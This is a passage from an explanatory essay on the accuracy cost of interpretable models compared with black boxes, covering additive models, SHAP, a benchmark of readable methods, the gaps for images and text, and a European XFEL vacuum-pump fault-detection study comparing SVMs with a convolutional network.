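Allowing each input a curve removes half of the black boxes' lead over the linear model. The remaining 0.017 is small but not always negligible. Out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes put 83 in the wrong order on average and the additive model 100, a fifth more. The true loss of accuracy may be somewhat larger, since a user would pick the best of the four black boxes for each dataset instead of an average one. But adding a few pairs of inputs can make an additive model more accurate while keeping it readable, as in Caruana and colleagues' model.

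The SHAP row shows what a user would gain by keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards. Selbæk and Hammer averaged the Shapley values for each input into a curve and used the sum of the curves as a model. This model predicted about as well as the additive model they had fitted directly. They attribute the black boxes' higher accuracy to interactions between inputs, which such curves cannot show. A user who looks only at the curves would therefore have no explanation for the part of the black box that makes it more accurate.

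Accuracy also depends on which readable model is used. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared nine readable methods on 137 datasets with numerical targets and seven on 79 datasets with two classes. For numerical targets, the best were explainable boosting machines, which are additive models that include pairs of inputs and are built from many small trees. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and linear models were among the worst. For two classes, explainable boosting machines had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did badly, but they found no stable order among the other methods.

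The study included no black-box models, so it does not measure how much accuracy readable models give up. It does show that a linear model is a poor proxy for readable models in general, especially when the target is a number. A method that searches for the best small decision tree took around 100 times as long as the usual method, which builds a tree one split at a time. The search produced much smaller trees that were only slightly less accurate.

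Neural networks should not be ranked first for accuracy on tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* reports that boosted trees generally beat deep networks on such data, and that additive models remain competitive with networks, particularly on small datasets. On Radhakrishnan and colleagues' 121 datasets, the Gaussian SVM also beat the neural network by more than 2 points on average, though it is not a readable model either.

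Developers have also begun to pretrain networks on many tables. Such a network takes the training cases of a new table as part of its input and can make predictions without further training. The result can still be readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that takes a table and produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

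### Images and text: a large gap

The gap is much larger for images. The network led by 24 points on the brain scans, which is an extreme case, but it also led by 12 points on the PASCAL VOC photographs, even though the SVM used carefully designed inputs.

Simple models are also less readable when the inputs are pixels. Each brain scan had 50,176 of them, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a doctor. This fits the decision tree's rating, which was 6 for heart disease but 4 for the scans. So a hospital that replaced the network with a tree would lose 31 points of accuracy and gain only a mediocre explanation. Rudin agrees that interpretability is harder to define for images. Rudin suggests building some forms of it into the networks themselves, and thinks this can be done without losing accuracy.

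For text, the loss of accuracy depends largely on whether the task can be done from single words. An SVM that receives only word counts cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", while a transformer can. The accuracy gap is likely to be large for questions about who did what, and smaller for sorting articles into sport and politics, where a few words often identify the topic.

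### Hand-made inputs at the European XFEL

An SVM can beat a neural network on raw signals if experts first convert the signals into a few informative inputs. Majid, Petrich and colleagues (2026), in *Towards data-driven predictive maintenance for vacuum ion pumps at European XFEL*, compared the two at a large X-ray laser in Germany. Its vacuum pumps can become saturated with gases such as argon and start to release them, causing occasional pressure peaks that are hard to tell from harmless ones. The data included 115 recordings of the fault and 14,927 of normal operation, each 15 minutes long with 76 pressure readings.

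A convolutional network received the recordings themselves, while the SVMs received only four numbers describing the spread and shape of each recording's pressure values. The engineers chose these numbers because vacuum experts had told them that peaks from faulty pumps rise and fall gradually, whereas other peaks are usually sudden.

Majid and colleagues then ran the trained models on three years of data from 54 other pumps. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults that the model finds, and is 1 for a perfect model. Because faults were so rare, they trained some SVMs with additional artificial examples, created by interpolating between the four numbers of real faults:

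| Model | F1 with real examples only | F1 with artificial examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian SVM | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Polynomial SVM | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional network | 0.61 | not tested |

The best SVM found 89% of the known faults, compared with 50% for the network, and 77% of each model's alarms were correct (41 of 53 for the SVM). The SVM identified five of the six pumps that had the fault and raised false alarms for eight others.

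The comparison was not quite fair to the network, which had no artificial examples to learn from. When the models were trained only on real examples, the network did better than two of the three SVMs, though not the linear one. The hand-made inputs may also have helped, because the average of two sets of four numbers still describes a plausible peak, whereas averaging two raw recordings whose peaks occur at different times would give a recording with two smaller peaks. The exact scores are uncertain because nobody could check all 1.1 million recordings, so Majid and colleagues estimated the share of faults found from 1,009 that they had labelled.

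The polynomial SVM's weights are no easier to read than those of other nonlinear SVMs, but this matters less with only four inputs. Engineers can plot the cases and see where a false alarm lies, and computing exact Shapley values involves only 16 subsets of inputs. When Majid and colleagues plotted the new faults, they saw that these lay far from the training faults, which explained why the models had become less accurate.

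The people who use a model still have to understand its inputs. One of the four is "hyperskewness", which few people outside statistics would recognise. Rossberg and colleagues have people rate how well they understand each input, then take the ten inputs most useful for prediction and keep the five that people understand best. They report that accuracy stayed high on both of their datasets, which concerned telephone customers and smokers.

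Majid and colleagues also treated cases inside the SVM's margin as undecided and left them to human experts. For the Gaussian SVM with artificial examples, this meant checking 34 of the 1,009 labelled recordings by hand, and its F1 score on the rest rose from 0.80 to 0.98.
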